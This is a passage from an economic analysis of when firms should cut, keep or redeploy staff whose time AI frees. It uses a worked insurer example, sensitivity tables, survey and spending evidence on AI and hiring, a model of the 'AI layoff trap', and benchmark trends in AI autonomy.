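The left side is the extra value of using the hours instead of saving them, and the right side is the cost of redesign. Both are shares of what the insurer pays the team. With the insurer's figures, the inequality becomes 0.8s − s² > 0.056, which holds when s is between about 8% and 72%.

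Below 8%, AI frees at most about three posts' worth of time, and even very good use of that time can't repay the $400,000 redesign. The insurer would instead leave three posts empty as people resigned, or add a few calls to everybody's week without changing the job. Above 72%, AI frees so much time that the last hours are worth very little, and an insurer that kept all 40 people would be paying many of them for those hours.

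The insurer's 60% falls within these limits. If it had left out the time that handlers spend checking the AI's work, it would have used 75%, and cutting 30 posts would have appeared about $130,000 better than keeping everyone.

### Whether to redesign at all

A firm that can combine redesign with job cuts needs a different test, which compares the mixed plan with cutting every freed post. The first freed hour is worth 1.6 times its cost if the insurer uses it and 0.8 times if the insurer cuts it. That difference of 0.8 falls in a straight line to zero at the break-even share of 40%, so the total gain is the area of a triangle 0.8 high and 0.4 wide, which is 0.16. Redesign therefore gains 16% of $180,000, or $28,800 per handler, for a cost of $10,000.

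In symbols, the area is (a − c)² ÷ 2b, so redesign is worthwhile if

(a − c)² > 2 × b × R ÷ (w × T)

The insurer passes the test easily, with 0.64 on the left side and 0.22 on the right. The test applies when AI frees more time than the break-even share. If AI frees less, the mixed plan has no spare posts to cut, and the insurer can use the inequality for keeping everyone instead.

Solving for a gives the lowest value of the first freed hour at which redesign still pays. The square root of 0.22 is 0.47, so a must be at least 0.8 + 0.47 = 1.27, or about $37 an hour. The estimate of 1.6 assumed that one call in 20 keeps a customer. At one in 25, redesign would barely repay its cost, and at one in 30 the insurer would do better to cut all 24 posts.

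A firm can easily miss this, because new work worth 1.1 times its cost would be a good use of time if the change were free. But the gain on the first few hours also has to cover the training, the new software and the slow months of learning.

### Which inputs matter most

The insurer can change one input at a time and see whether the best plan changes. In this table, the break-even share for the mixed plan is recalculated after each change, and the gains are calculated as if the insurer could cut part of a post.

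| What changes | Break-even share | Cut 24 posts | Keep everyone | Mixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | $3.46m | $3.92m | $4.21m |
| First hour worth 1.2 times its cost | 20% | $3.46m | $2.19m | $3.34m |
| First hour worth 2.0 times its cost | 60% | $3.46m | $5.65m | Same as keeping everyone |
| Redundancy costs $18,000 | 35% | $3.89m | $3.92m | $4.37m |
| Redundancy costs $54,000 | 45% | $3.02m | $3.92m | $4.08m |
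| Redesign costs $5,000 | 40% | $3.46m | $4.12m | $4.41m |
| Redesign costs $20,000 | 40% | $3.46m | $3.52m | $3.81m |
| Horizon of 1 year | 60% | $0.58m | $1.04m | Same as keeping everyone |
| Horizon of 5 years | 36% | $6.34m | $6.80m | $7.49m |

The result depends by far the most on the value of the first freed hour. Lowering it by a quarter, from 1.6 to 1.2, makes cutting all 24 posts the best plan, while raising it by a quarter makes keeping everyone the best plan. The rate at which the value of freed hours falls, b, has the next largest effect. The break-even share would be 53% if b were 1.5 instead of 2, and 32% if b were 2.5. Changing D by a quarter moves the break-even share by only 2.5 points, or one handler.

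This is awkward because a and b are the inputs a firm knows least about. Its finance department can calculate severance to the dollar, but it has to guess the value of calling a worried customer. TechSpot and Stan report rehiring figures that put the cost of a redundancy between roughly $33,000 and $40,000, and across that range the break-even share stays between 39% and 41%.

Fofanah's simulation gives a similar ranking for a whole labour market, with 300 job seekers and 25 firms. When firing cost so much that firms dismissed nobody, the number of people who lost work to AI fell from about 12 to 5. Some still lost work because firms hired AI for new openings. Customers' response to lower prices made a larger difference. When they bought a lot more as prices fell, fewer than one person lost work on average, and when they bought only a little more, about 22 did. Fofanah chose the figures to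 show a mechanism, so they don't predict real markets, but they are another reason for a firm to focus on estimating what extra work is worth.

Lost time has much the same effect as a lower value of a. Workers in Suh and Oh's Korean survey saved time with AI but mostly did not produce more as a result. If a quarter of the insurer's freed hours were lost this way, the mixed plan's advantage over cutting 24 posts would shrink from about $750,000 to $110,000. If 30% were lost, cutting the posts would have the advantage.

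A shorter horizon makes redundancy less attractive because the firm has less time to earn back the $36,000. With one year, the break-even share is 60% and the firm should make nobody redundant. With a very long horizon, the redundancy cost hardly matters and the share falls towards 30%. A firm that expects its AI to change every year should therefore be slower to cut posts than one that expects its present system to last.

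R, the redesign cost per handler, falls as the team grows. It is $31,000 for a team of five, $19,000 for ten and $7,300 for 400. With ten handlers, the mixed plan of redeploying four and cutting two still comes out ahead, but only by about $100,000 over three years. With five, R exceeds the $28,800 that redesign gains per handler, so cutting the posts is cheaper unless several such teams share one design.

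A small error in the threshold costs the insurer little. If it redeploys 50% of the team's time instead of 40%, it keeps four handlers too many and loses $72,000 over three years, less than 2% of the gain. The loss grows with the square of the error, so redeploying 60%, which means keeping everyone, loses four times as much. There is therefore little point in arguing over whether the break-even share is 38% or 42%.

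### Why "cut above 50%" fails

A manager with 20 departments will want a simpler rule, such as cutting posts wherever AI can do more than half of the work. At this insurer, that rule would cut 24 posts and leave the firm about $750,000 worse off than the mixed plan would.

The rule would also make people's jobs depend on tiny differences in measurement. It would keep all 40 handlers if the share were 49% but end 20 posts if it were 51%, whereas the break-even formula would end four posts in either case. Changing who checks the AI's cover decisions moved the insurer's share from 60% to 55%, and a different sample of claims could easily shift it as much.

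The rule also treats departments the same even when freed time is worth more in one than in another. Suppose a payroll department and a law firm's contracts team each have 40 people, the same costs as the claims team, and AI that frees 60% of their time. In payroll, the first freed hour is worth 0.9 times its cost, because the payslips are already correct. The lawyers have a queue of clients, so their first freed hour is worth 1.5 times its cost. In both teams, the value of freed time falls half as fast as it does in claims, so b is 1.

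| | Payroll | Contracts team |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even share | 10% | 70% |
| Gain from cutting 24 posts | $3.46m | $3.46m |
| Gain from keeping everyone | $2.19m | $4.78m |
| Best plan | Cut 24 posts | Keep everyone |

In payroll, even the 10% isn't worth using, because the gain on so few hours would never cover the cost of the redesign. Any single cut-off below 60% would eliminate 24 jobs worth keeping in the contracts team, while one above 60% would keep 24 people in payroll with very little to do.

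Fixed cut-offs can help decide which roles to examine more closely. The consultancy BCG used two to sort 165 million American jobs. It set aside roles in which AI could automate less than 40% of working time, the average across all occupations, and divided those again at 25%. For the 43% of jobs above the 40% line, it asked whether AI could do the work without people's judgement, and whether customers would buy more if the work became cheaper.

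Only 12% of American jobs failed on both counts, so BCG put just over a quarter of the jobs above the line in the group where it expects AI to replace people outright. Call-centre staff are in that group because AI can handle routine queries from start to finish and cheaper calls don't make customers ring more often. Software engineers are also above the line, but BCG expects their numbers to hold steady or grow. BCG's 40% is the share of a job that AI could do, which is a different measure from the insurer's break-even share, also 40%.

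The average share also doesn't show how the work fits together. In the insurer's formula, a and b reflect the focus effect that Gans and Goldfarb describe, because hours are more valuable to a team whose remaining tasks improve a lot with extra attention.

*Elevate Before You Eliminate* (2026), a position paper, would replace the cut-off with a presumption against AI layoffs, which a firm could overturn with evidence. It mainly argues that a role seems to run out of valuable work because the firm has kept the old job design, and that the role would have more valuable work if the firm retrained people, let them make more decisions and gave them new tasks. In the insurer's calculation, b would then be smaller than it first appears. If it fell from 2 to 1.33, the break-even share would be 60% and all 40 handlers would stay.

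That may be true of claims, where nobody has yet spent eight hours a week recovering money from other insurers. It is less convincing for payroll, where even the first hour is worth less than it costs. The presumption is most useful when the new work is cheap to try, because a firm can then find out which kind of department it has before anyone loses a job.

### What the calculation leaves out

The insurer has treated a dollar saved in three years as equal to a dollar today. Most firms discount future money, which gives the upfront one-off costs more weight. Discounted at 8% a year, the mixed plan is worth $3.52 million, keeping everyone is worth $3.31 million, and cutting 24 posts is worth $2.85 million. The break-even share rises to 42%, and the plans rank in the same order.

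In a team of seven, the break-even share would mean ending 1.4 posts, but posts come in whole numbers. Rounding down to one costs only about $4,000 over three years, so a firm that is unsure should round down. If one turns out to be too few, the firm can leave another post empty later, whereas refilling a post after ending it means paying for both a redundancy and a recruitment.

The insurer could instead cut the eight posts over two years by not replacing people who leave. The posts would last about a year longer on average, which would cost roughly $160,000 after subtracting the value of the handlers' work in that time. But the insurer would avoid $240,000 in severance, consultation and rehiring costs, leaving it about $80,000 better off.

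Redundancies can also make the people who stay less productive. *Measuring the Indirect Effects of Adverse Employer Behaviour on Worker Productivity* (Heinz, Jeworrek and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment in which people took a two-shift job in a call centre and the researchers laid off some of them before the second shift. The remaining workers were 12% less productive than two comparison groups. The researchers found suggestive evidence that these workers were reacting to unfair treatment and had not simply lost faith in the job or the managers. HR managers who predicted the results interpreted them the same way.

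The insurer's $36,000 covers much less than this, about an hour a week for a year from each of the 32 handlers who stay. If their output also fell by 5% for all three years, the loss would be $288,000, enough to wipe out the mixed plan's lead over keeping everyone. If output instead fell by 12% for one year, the loss would be $230,000 and the mixed plan would stay slightly ahead.

Two shifts are too few to show how long the drop would last among people who have worked together for ten years. It might fade in a month, or it might be worse because they have lost friends. Either way, the estimate is a reason to prefer leaving posts empty when people resign, since handlers are less likely to see a resignation as unfair.

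The largest omission is uncertainty. Suppose the insurer thinks the first freed hour is equally likely to be worth 1.2 or 2.0 times its cost. The average is still 1.6, so the mixed plan still has an expected gain of $4.21 million, but it is not the best plan in either case. If the insurer knew the true value in advance, it would cut 24 posts at 1.2 and keep everyone at 2.0, for an average gain of $4.55 million, so knowing would be worth about $340,000.

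Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, analyses a similar choice between deploying an AI system fully, running a pilot and waiting. Greater uncertainty makes pilots and waiting more valuable, because a firm that has not yet committed can drop the idea if it turns out badly. A pilot is better than waiting only if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI, and the model is theoretical, with numbers that are not based on data from real firms.

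Redundancies are the hardest commitment for the insurer to undo. It can redesign the job for all 40 handlers, measure what the new work brings in during the first year, and then decide how many posts to end. With the two equally likely values, this brings in about $4.21 million on average, the same as ending eight posts at the start and making no further cuts. Ending eight posts at the start and deciding about the rest after a year would bring in about $4.26 million. The extra $50,000 is less than even a brief drop in morale would probably cost, so the insurer loses little by waiting.

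The firm can use the hours while it waits. Leaving 24 posts' worth of time idle would cost $1.44 million a year, several times what the information is worth.

The insurer's calculation also leaves out costs that fall on others. Handlers who lose their jobs spend less, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that competing firms ignore most of this effect because each loses only a small part of the spending it eliminates. With their illustrative figures, competing firms automate twice as much as would be best even for the firms themselves. One claims team is too small to affect the demand for insurance, so the insurer has no reason to change its plan. A government considering thousands of such decisions together might have a reason to intervene.

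### A short procedure

1. Measure the share of time AI frees, after subtracting checking and any extra work from splitting the role. Use the low end of the range.
2. Choose the number of years, and use the same number for redundancy and redesign.
3. Work out D and R for this team, including the costs that another department pays.
4. Try the new work with a few randomly chosen people, at two different numbers of hours a week, to estimate a and b.
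5. Check that the first freed hour is worth enough to repay the redesign. If it isn't, compare the cost of redundancies with that of leaving posts empty.
6. Calculate the break-even share. If AI frees more time than that, multiply the difference by the size of the team and round down to get the number of posts to end.
7. Repeat the calculation with a lower value for the first freed hour and with a quarter of the freed time lost.
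8. Before the trial starts, write down which result would lead to redundancies and which would rule them out.

Tewari recommends the last step for any pilot, because a trial with no agreed end can become a permanent expense. The step also protects staff, who would otherwise be judged against a standard that managers chose after seeing the results.

### Warning signs

A firm has probably set its threshold badly if any of these are true:

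- The number of posts to end matches a savings target that somebody announced before the measurement.
- The automatable share comes from routine cases. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), which studies the automation of governance reviews inside organisations, points out that success on these doesn't show whether the remaining cases cost more than average.
- Managers have compared cutting every freed post with keeping everyone, and nothing in between.
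- The manager who decides doesn't pay the severance. With D at zero, the claims team would appear to need 12 redundancies instead of eight.
- The case for keeping people values every freed hour like the first one. At 1.6 times their cost, the 24 posts' worth of time would seem to bring in $6.9 million instead of $4.3 million.
- The budget counts the same hours twice, as wages saved in one department's plan and as extra output in another's.
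- Nobody can name the work that the freed hours will go to.
- One threshold covers every department.
- A change of two points in the measured share would change the fate of half the team.

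## What firms have done, and what pushes them towards cuts

The insurer's best plan was to cut eight posts and use the rest of the freed time for new work. Companies that already use AI have mostly kept their staff and hired fewer people.

### What 58 companies told Anthropic

For *Working with AI*, Anthropic held 66 interviews with staff and managers at 58 American companies that use Claude. The counts below come from Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, and from Neely. A company can appear in more than one row.

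| What the company did because of AI | Companies, out of 58 |
|---|---|
| Hired fewer people | about 39 (two-thirds) |
| Hired more people, mainly to roll out the tools | 10 |
| Cut outsourced work | 9 |
| Dismissed staff who refused to use AI | 5 |
| Ended posts that AI had automated | 2 |

The interviewers also asked what each use of AI had achieved. Among the uses where people named a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% helped its employees, mostly by removing tedious work. Only 1% gave anybody more time off.

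AI can mainly raise output while most of the companies hire less, because existing staff often do the work that new hires would have done. When the insurer's 40 handlers process a quarter more claims, the head of claims reports higher output, and the insurer doesn't hire the ten people it would otherwise have needed. The 55% is therefore weak evidence of whether AI spared jobs.

The threshold calculation helps to explain why firms start with vacancies. With a redundancy cost of $36,000, the insurer's break-even share is 40%. Ending a contractor's work costs close to nothing, which lowers the break-even share to 30%. If the post is vacant, the insurer also avoids $20,000 in recruiting costs. An hour saved is then worth 1 + 20,000 ÷ 180,000 = 1.11 times its cost, and the break-even share is (1.6 − 1.11) ÷ 2, or about 24%. The insurer may therefore have enough new work to justify keeping a handler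 but not enough to justify hiring one.

Contractors abroad have been among the first to lose work. One financial company in the interviews dropped more than 100 overseas data and development contractors. The researchers think such cuts could be an early warning for countries that sell business services.

Some firms cut hiring before they see the productivity gains they expect from AI. One company brought in an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules, expected its reviewers to get through twice as much work, and cut its planned hiring by more than 90%. Managers then couldn't persuade the reviewers to take on double the work. Some reviewers finished a review in two minutes while others still needed more than ten, and the managers considered offering gift cards to get reviewers to work faster.

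Anthropic interviewed its own customers about a product it sells them. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researchers chose companies for their range and did not aim for a representative sample. The sample leaves out companies that tried Claude and gave up, and it counts a 20-person startup as much as a bank. The interviews were anonymous, so managers had less reason to hide a layoff, but they could still describe one as a restructuring. The study is good evidence of how firms reduce their need for people, but not of how many jobs that adds up to.

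### Firms that started small

Startups can choose to stay small without having to dismiss anyone. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared startups built around AI with other startups of the same age in the same industry. They used companies from the Y Combinator startup programme and American firms that first raised venture capital between 2020 and 2024. The AI-native firms were 25% smaller but had similar valuations, so their valuation per employee was about a third higher. Engineers made up a larger share of their staff, while the shares of entry-level staff and managers were each about 15% lower.

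Founders' estimates are much larger. In Anthropic's interviews, founders of six startups guessed that without AI they would need, on average, four times as many people, which would mean AI had made their companies 75% smaller. They may have been counting the people needed to do everything their company now does, including work it would never have attempted without AI. The startups in Kim and Koning's comparison group may also use AI tools, which would narrow the measured gap.

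The comparison can't show that AI caused the difference, because founders who like small teams may also be the ones who build around AI. Valuations measure what investors expect, and investors were keen on AI in those years. Kim and Koning also found that a main way these startups grew without large teams was by building AI into the products they sell, which is different from an insurer giving its claims handlers better software.

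Anthropic is an extreme case of a firm that grew while hiring a smaller share of juniors. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an account of the study by Wilmers and colleagues, reports that juniors fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. About a third of machine-learning team managers said in April that they had hired fewer people because of AI. Juniors' share of the technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, but the company tripled in size over the past year. If its technical staff also tripled, it would now have about twice as many juniors as before. Few employers grow that fast. At a company of constant size, the same fall in share would remove a third of junior posts.

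### What firms stopped paying for

Spending records can show whether established firms replaced people they were already paying. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses data from Ramp, Stevens's employer, which handles card payments and bills for other firms. The share of those firms' spending that went to freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that bought freelance work in the spring of 2022 bought none three years later.

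These trends could be unrelated, so Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT with firms that had used them little. The heavy users cut their freelance spending most and adopted AI earliest. For each dollar they cut, they spent three cents more on AI, while the next group spent 30 cents more.

The three-cent figure has attracted attention as a measure of how cheaply AI replaces people, but it is shaky. Stevens also reports that the heaviest users' freelance share fell by 15 percentage points while their AI share rose by 0.8, which is about five cents of AI spending for each dollar cut from freelancers. The data leave out AI from Google, Meta and Microsoft, and the pay of any engineers who make the AI work. The heaviest users had also been spending unusually large amounts in late 2021, so part of the fall in their freelance share may be a return to normal.

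Across all the firms, AI's share of spending rose by more than five times as much as the freelance share fell, so most AI spending must have gone on something other than replacing freelancers. The insurer would be wrong to expect the same saving on its own staff, because freelance work is about the easiest kind to hand over to AI. The client has already described the task, priced it and separated it from other work.

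### Young workers

If AI reduces jobs mainly by slowing hiring, people looking for their first job should be affected first, and payroll records suggest that they have been. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used data from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms for five years, according to a summary by SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. In occupations highly exposed to AI, such as customer service, employment of the youngest workers has fallen behind, while employment of older workers has stayed stable or grown. Neely notes that most of the gap comes from weaker hiring.

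Comparing age groups within an occupation rules out causes that affect everyone in it equally, but not causes that mainly affect beginners, such as a slowdown in hiring. SIEPR reports that other researchers have found similar declines in Britain and the United States from 2022, but interest rates also rose steeply that year, and ChatGPT was not released until November. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave open how much of the gap AI caused. Their sample also excludes firms founded during the five years it covers, so it misses any young people those firms hired.

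Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), which introduced observed exposure, measured how often people start new jobs. According to Switzer, an Australian business site, young people's rate of finding jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower after ChatGPT than in 2022, with no such fall for workers over 25. Some young people may have stayed in the jobs they had, gone into other occupations or returned to education. Stevens also cites a study with the opposite result, in which American industries more exposed to language models gained jobs and pay compared with others, especially for younger and more educated workers. That study compared industries within states, so an industry could gain young workers overall while its most exposed occupations hired fewer of them.

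The hiring data raise a practical problem for employers, the loss of training for junior staff, which doesn't show up in the wage bill. One company in Anthropic's interviews decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now query the database themselves. It saved the salaries but lost the people who, by defending their queries, would have learned which results to doubt. A law firm in the same study has junior and senior lawyers revise AI's drafts together, so that juniors still learn to judge a document they didn't write.

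### Savings that managers can see

A firm can put an amount and a date on a wage saving, but it can only estimate the value of new work. This is because nobody can tell which customers would have left without a phone call, and the insurer has to wait a year to see who renews. The next table separates the figures for the three plans in the threshold calculation into those the finance department can read off the payroll and invoices and those it has to accept on trust.

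| | Cut 24 posts | Keep everyone | Cut 8 posts and redeploy 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages saved minus one-off costs, first year | $0.58m | −$0.40m | −$0.21m |
| Wages saved minus one-off costs, three years | $3.46m | −$0.40m | $0.75m |
| Estimated value of new work, three years | $0 | $4.32m | $3.46m |

Over three years the mixed plan is worth about $750,000 more than cutting 24 posts, but in the first year's budget it looks about $780,000 worse. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's costs has a good reason to choose the cuts, even if everybody agrees on the estimates.

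Managers also suspect that employees keep the time AI saves for themselves. An executive interviewed by Anthropic found that employees wouldn't disclose the ten hours a week AI saved them because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. A private equity manager suspected that some employees at the fund's portfolio companies were in effect working half days. Cutting jobs is the one sure way for such a manager to turn the saved time into money.

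The insurer can reduce this bias by starting with new work that leaves a financial record. Money recovered from another driver's insurer arrives with a claim number attached, so a finance director will accept the case for eight hours a week of recoveries sooner than the case for eight hours of calls to worried customers, even if the calls are worth more in the end.

### Investors, and AI as the stated reason

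Companies listed on a stock exchange also answer to shareholders. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), the researcher Mark Ma describes a study of hundreds of AI investment and layoff announcements made by American public companies over five years. As announcements of AI investment became more frequent, so did job cuts that companies attributed to AI. Ma argues that managers who have spent heavily on AI must soon show a return, and that cutting pay costs is the quickest way to do so. Some companies cut jobs before they invested, to free money for AI, so AI had not yet done any of those employees' work.

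Investors have not reliably rewarded the cuts. The average change in the share price was close to zero, and in more than half of cases it was negative or negligible. Executives are likely to remember one exception, the payments company Block, whose shares jumped when it cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Investors may have already expected many of the cuts, so the near-zero average is weak evidence that they think cutting is a mistake.

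Ma and colleagues also analysed millions of reviews on Glassdoor, where employees rate their employers. Comments about AI were much more negative than reviews in general, and firms whose staff felt better about AI were more productive. Ma concludes that layoffs damage the goodwill firms need to benefit from AI. But poor performance could also make staff more negative about AI, since people at a struggling company have more reason to fear any new technology. The call-centre experiment by Heinz and colleagues, in which the workers who stayed became 12% less productive, is stronger evidence for Ma's view because the researchers carried out the layoffs themselves.

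The same article cites an Atlanta Federal Reserve study in which about 90% of executives said that AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies. If they are right, many of the cuts that firms blame on AI can't be explained by time that AI has already saved. The firms may instead be cutting jobs because they expect future gains, need to pay for the technology, or are dealing with weak sales and earlier over-hiring.

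American employers cited AI for about 55,000 job cuts in 2025, out of more than a million. MIT FutureTech's *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) cautioned that it was too soon to tell how much AI was to blame, even where companies named it. The count can also be too low, because a company that stops replacing people who leave has nothing to announce. An employer can test its own reasons more strictly by asking how many hours a week AI has freed in the team it plans to cut, and if nobody has measured those hours, the cut has some other reason.

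### When sales fall

A recession strengthens these pressures and weakens the case for redesign. If sales fall because worried customers cancel policies whatever the handlers say, the value of the insurer's first freed hour might drop from 1.6 times its cost to 1.3. The break-even share would then fall from 40% to 25%, and the number of posts to cut would rise from eight to 14. The redesign would barely repay its cost, since the first freed hour must be worth at least 1.27 times its own cost.

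People also resign less when other employers aren't hiring. If two handlers a year leave instead of four, the insurer can't shrink enough by leaving posts empty, so it makes people redundant when a hiring freeze would have been enough in a good year.

The insurer can still overreact to a recession. If the recession lasts for one of the three years in its calculation, the first freed hour is worth 1.5 times its cost on average. The break-even share is 35%, and the insurer should end ten posts. A manager who treated the worst year as permanent would end four too many, and might have to recruit again once customers returned.

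### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap*, by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, describes a pressure that comes from competition between firms, whereas budgets and share prices act on each firm separately. Workers are also customers, so when a firm replaces them with AI, it keeps all the wages it saves but shares the loss of their spending with every other firm that sold to them.

The model has several identical firms, each choosing what share of its jobs to automate. AI does a job for less than the wage, but each further job costs more to integrate than the one before. People who lose their jobs recover part of their pay through new work or benefits. Of the rest, they would have spent a certain share on what these firms sell:

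spending lost per job = wage × share of pay not recovered × share of pay spent in the sector

One of the paper's examples has seven firms. AI costs 30% of the wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their pay, and workers spend half of their pay in the sector. Automating a job that pays $60,000 a year saves $42,000 and removes 60,000 × 0.7 × 0.5 = $21,000 of spending in the sector. Each firm loses a seventh of that, or $3,000. So the firm that automates the job weighs a $42,000 saving against a $3,000 loss, and its six rivals lose the other $18,000.

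The cost of integrating the next job rises steadily, from nothing for the first job to $60,000 for the last. Each firm stops when that cost reaches $39,000, after automating 65% of its jobs. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole $21,000 and stop after automating 35% of their jobs. The table shows one firm's yearly gain for each job it started with.

| | The other six automate 35% | The other six automate 65% |
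|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | $3,675 | −$1,725 |
| This firm automates 65% | $6,375 | $975 |

Whatever the others do, a firm is $2,700 better off at 65%. All seven therefore choose 65% and end up with $975, when they could have had $3,675. Workers' income falls by 45.5% instead of 24.5%. Foreseeing this doesn't change the outcome, because a firm that holds back alone still loses the sales and also gives up the savings.

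More competition makes the trap worse. A single firm would bear the whole loss and automate only 35%. With a very large number of firms, each would automate 70%, and on these figures their gain would disappear. Better AI also widens the gap, because each firm produces more to win customers from the others, and when they all do this, none of them gains customers.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on automation equal to the loss that each firm imposes on its rivals, which in this example is $18,000 a year per automated job. Each firm would then choose on its own to automate 35% of jobs. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, and if displaced workers recovered 60% of their pay instead of 30%, the tax could fall to about $10,300.

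They find that other policies work less well. A universal basic income raises everybody's spending by a fixed amount, so automating one more job is as profitable as before. A tax on profits takes the same proportion however much the firm automates. Retraining and giving workers shares in the company narrow the gap but don't close it. An agreement among firms breaks down because each does better by ignoring it, and rivals can't easily see how much work a firm has automated.

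### What the model needs

The size of the trap depends on the share of their pay that workers spend with the firms that employ them. A share of one half is plausible only if the "sector" covers most of what ordinary households buy. If workers spend 5% of their pay on insurance, each job an insurer automates removes about $2,100 of spending on insurance, and competing insurers would automate at most 3.5 percentage points too much. The effect on the whole economy could still be large, but it would come from all industries combined, and the model includes only one.

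The model's conclusion also depends on displaced workers ending up poorer. If they moved to better-paid jobs, each firm that automated would create customers for its rivals, and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this and answer that people displaced in the past have had large, lasting losses of earnings.

Economists are likely to object that the wages a firm saves don't disappear. They go to its owners, who spend or invest them, and if the owners save more, interest rates should fall until somebody borrows the money. The paper's reply is that owners buy different things, which firms serving the mass market can't quickly learn to make. Falling interest rates also don't help if rates are already near zero, or if the workers' loss is permanent and they can't borrow against higher future earnings. American rates were near zero for much of 2009 to 2021 but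 rose well above it in 2022.

In early 2026, business investment overtook consumer spending as the main contributor to American growth. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see this as a sign of strain, but it fits at least as well with the objection that profits return to the economy as demand, because investment is one way they do.

The model also overstates losses. In its basic version, firms produce the same quantity however much they automate, so when spending falls, the price falls and customers get the same goods for less. The totals for workers and owners are in money and don't include this benefit, so part of what looks like a loss to everybody is a gain to buyers.

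The rest of the evidence here suggests that the model also leaves out two possibilities: firms can redeploy staff, and AI can give customers new reasons to spend. Faisal reports that about half of the uses of AI that raised output in Anthropic's interviews improved products or created new ones. A firm that can find such work for its existing staff, as the insurer can for 16 posts' worth of time, doesn't take spending away from anybody.

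A tax on each automated job would cost the insurer $432,000 a year for its 24 posts' worth of automated work, even if it kept all 40 handlers on full pay. A tax on each post it ends would come closer to the harm the model describes. At $18,000 a year for three years, it would raise the cost of a redundancy from $36,000 to $90,000 and the break-even share from 40% to 55%, so the insurer would end two posts instead of eight. But the insurer could avoid this tax, and shift the harm to people it would otherwise have hired, by leaving posts empty when people resign or by growing without recruiting. Growing without recruiting accounted for most of the reduced hiring in Anthropic's interviews.

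## Revisiting the decision as AI improves

The insurer decided to cut eight posts after testing one AI system once. Much better systems will arrive within the three years its plan covers. They could make the 32 remaining handlers more valuable or make many of them unnecessary.

### The autonomy threshold

Luis Garicano uses the term "autonomy threshold" for the level of ability at which AI can complete a task alone, according to the Markus' Academy summary of the July 2026 talk. Below it, better AI makes a person more productive, as cruise control helps a driver. Above it, AI replaces the person, as a self-driving car replaces a driver.

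A worker's position can therefore keep improving until it collapses. Silicon Continent's *A New Year's letter to a young person* gives the example of a junior customer support agent whose software passes on what senior agents know. The agent gets better at the job as the software improves, until the software can do the job alone. So rising output per worker doesn't show that the workers' jobs are safe.

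The insurer can estimate the threshold for a task. Its handlers each spend three hours a week checking the AI's decisions on cover, which costs $180,000 a year. Suppose a wrong decision that gets through costs $1,000 to correct. The checks pay for themselves only if they catch at least 180 mistakes a year, or one in about 280 of the insurer's 50,000 claims. If the AI makes fewer mistakes than that, the insurer saves money by not checking. If a wrong decision costs $10,000, because some customers go to court, the checks break even at 18 mistakes a year.

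Showing that the AI has reached the threshold also costs money. To be fairly sure that it errs less than once in 280 claims, the insurer needs a run of about 830 settled claims without a mistake. Marking them would take a senior handler about 280 hours and cost $8,000. The stricter limit would require 8,300 claims and $80,000 of marking, so an insurer might reasonably keep checking the AI's work rather than pay for the proof.

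The law and customers can also raise the threshold. Garicano points out that notaries in much of Europe have work because the law requires it, though today's technology doesn't make it necessary. Garicano also argues that people who can't judge a decision judge the process behind it. A family whose fire claim fails may want a person to have decided it, even if the AI makes fewer mistakes.

Below the threshold, better AI doesn't always raise a worker's value. *The Turing Valley* (2024) models problems that need two kinds of knowledge, with AI ahead of people in one and behind in the other. In the version where people and AI don't combine their knowledge, a person's pay depends on the share of the AI's failures that person can solve. Suppose AI settles 60 of 100 claims, handlers can settle 20 of the other 40, and the last 20 need an outside expert. If AI improves at something handlers can't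 do and settles ten of the expert's claims, the share of remaining claims that handlers can settle rises from half to two thirds (20 of 30). If AI instead improves at what handlers do well and settles eight of their claims and two of the expert's, that share falls to 40% (12 of 30).

### Why the last tasks can go at once

A reader of aleximas pointed out that firms' stronger incentive to automate the last task in a job also affects timing. Firms will hold off on automating a job made of connected tasks while several tasks remain, then automate it suddenly once advances elsewhere have left only one.

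Suppose a handler in a small office looks after marine claims, and calls and disputes are the only tasks left in the role. No colleague can take over either task, so automating just one saves no wages. Automating each would cost the insurer $75,000, and cutting the post would save $144,000 over three years after the cost of redundancy. Automating both would cost $150,000, more than it would save, so the insurer does nothing. Then its claims software supplier adds call handling at no extra charge. Automating disputes still costs $75,000 but now saves $144,000, so the insurer cuts the post, even though AI has become no better or cheaper at disputes.

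A team of 40 would shrink more gradually, because the insurer can pool the leftover hours and cut jobs a few at a time. Gans adds that a job may not end suddenly because, when some tasks disappear, the others may expand or new ones may emerge. The redesigned handler, who also recovers money and queries invoices, has more tasks left to automate than a handler who is given no new work to fill the freed hours.

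### How fast AI is improving

The Remote Labor Index measures how much freelance work AI can do without help, using projects in fields such as architecture, video, graphic design and data analysis. The score is the share of projects in which people judge the AI's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

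Better models explain only part of the rise. For the July results, the Center also gave agents more professional software, up to 24 hours per project, a budget of up to $150, and a second agent to criticise their work. An insurer that tests a new model with its old set-up may therefore miss much of the improvement.

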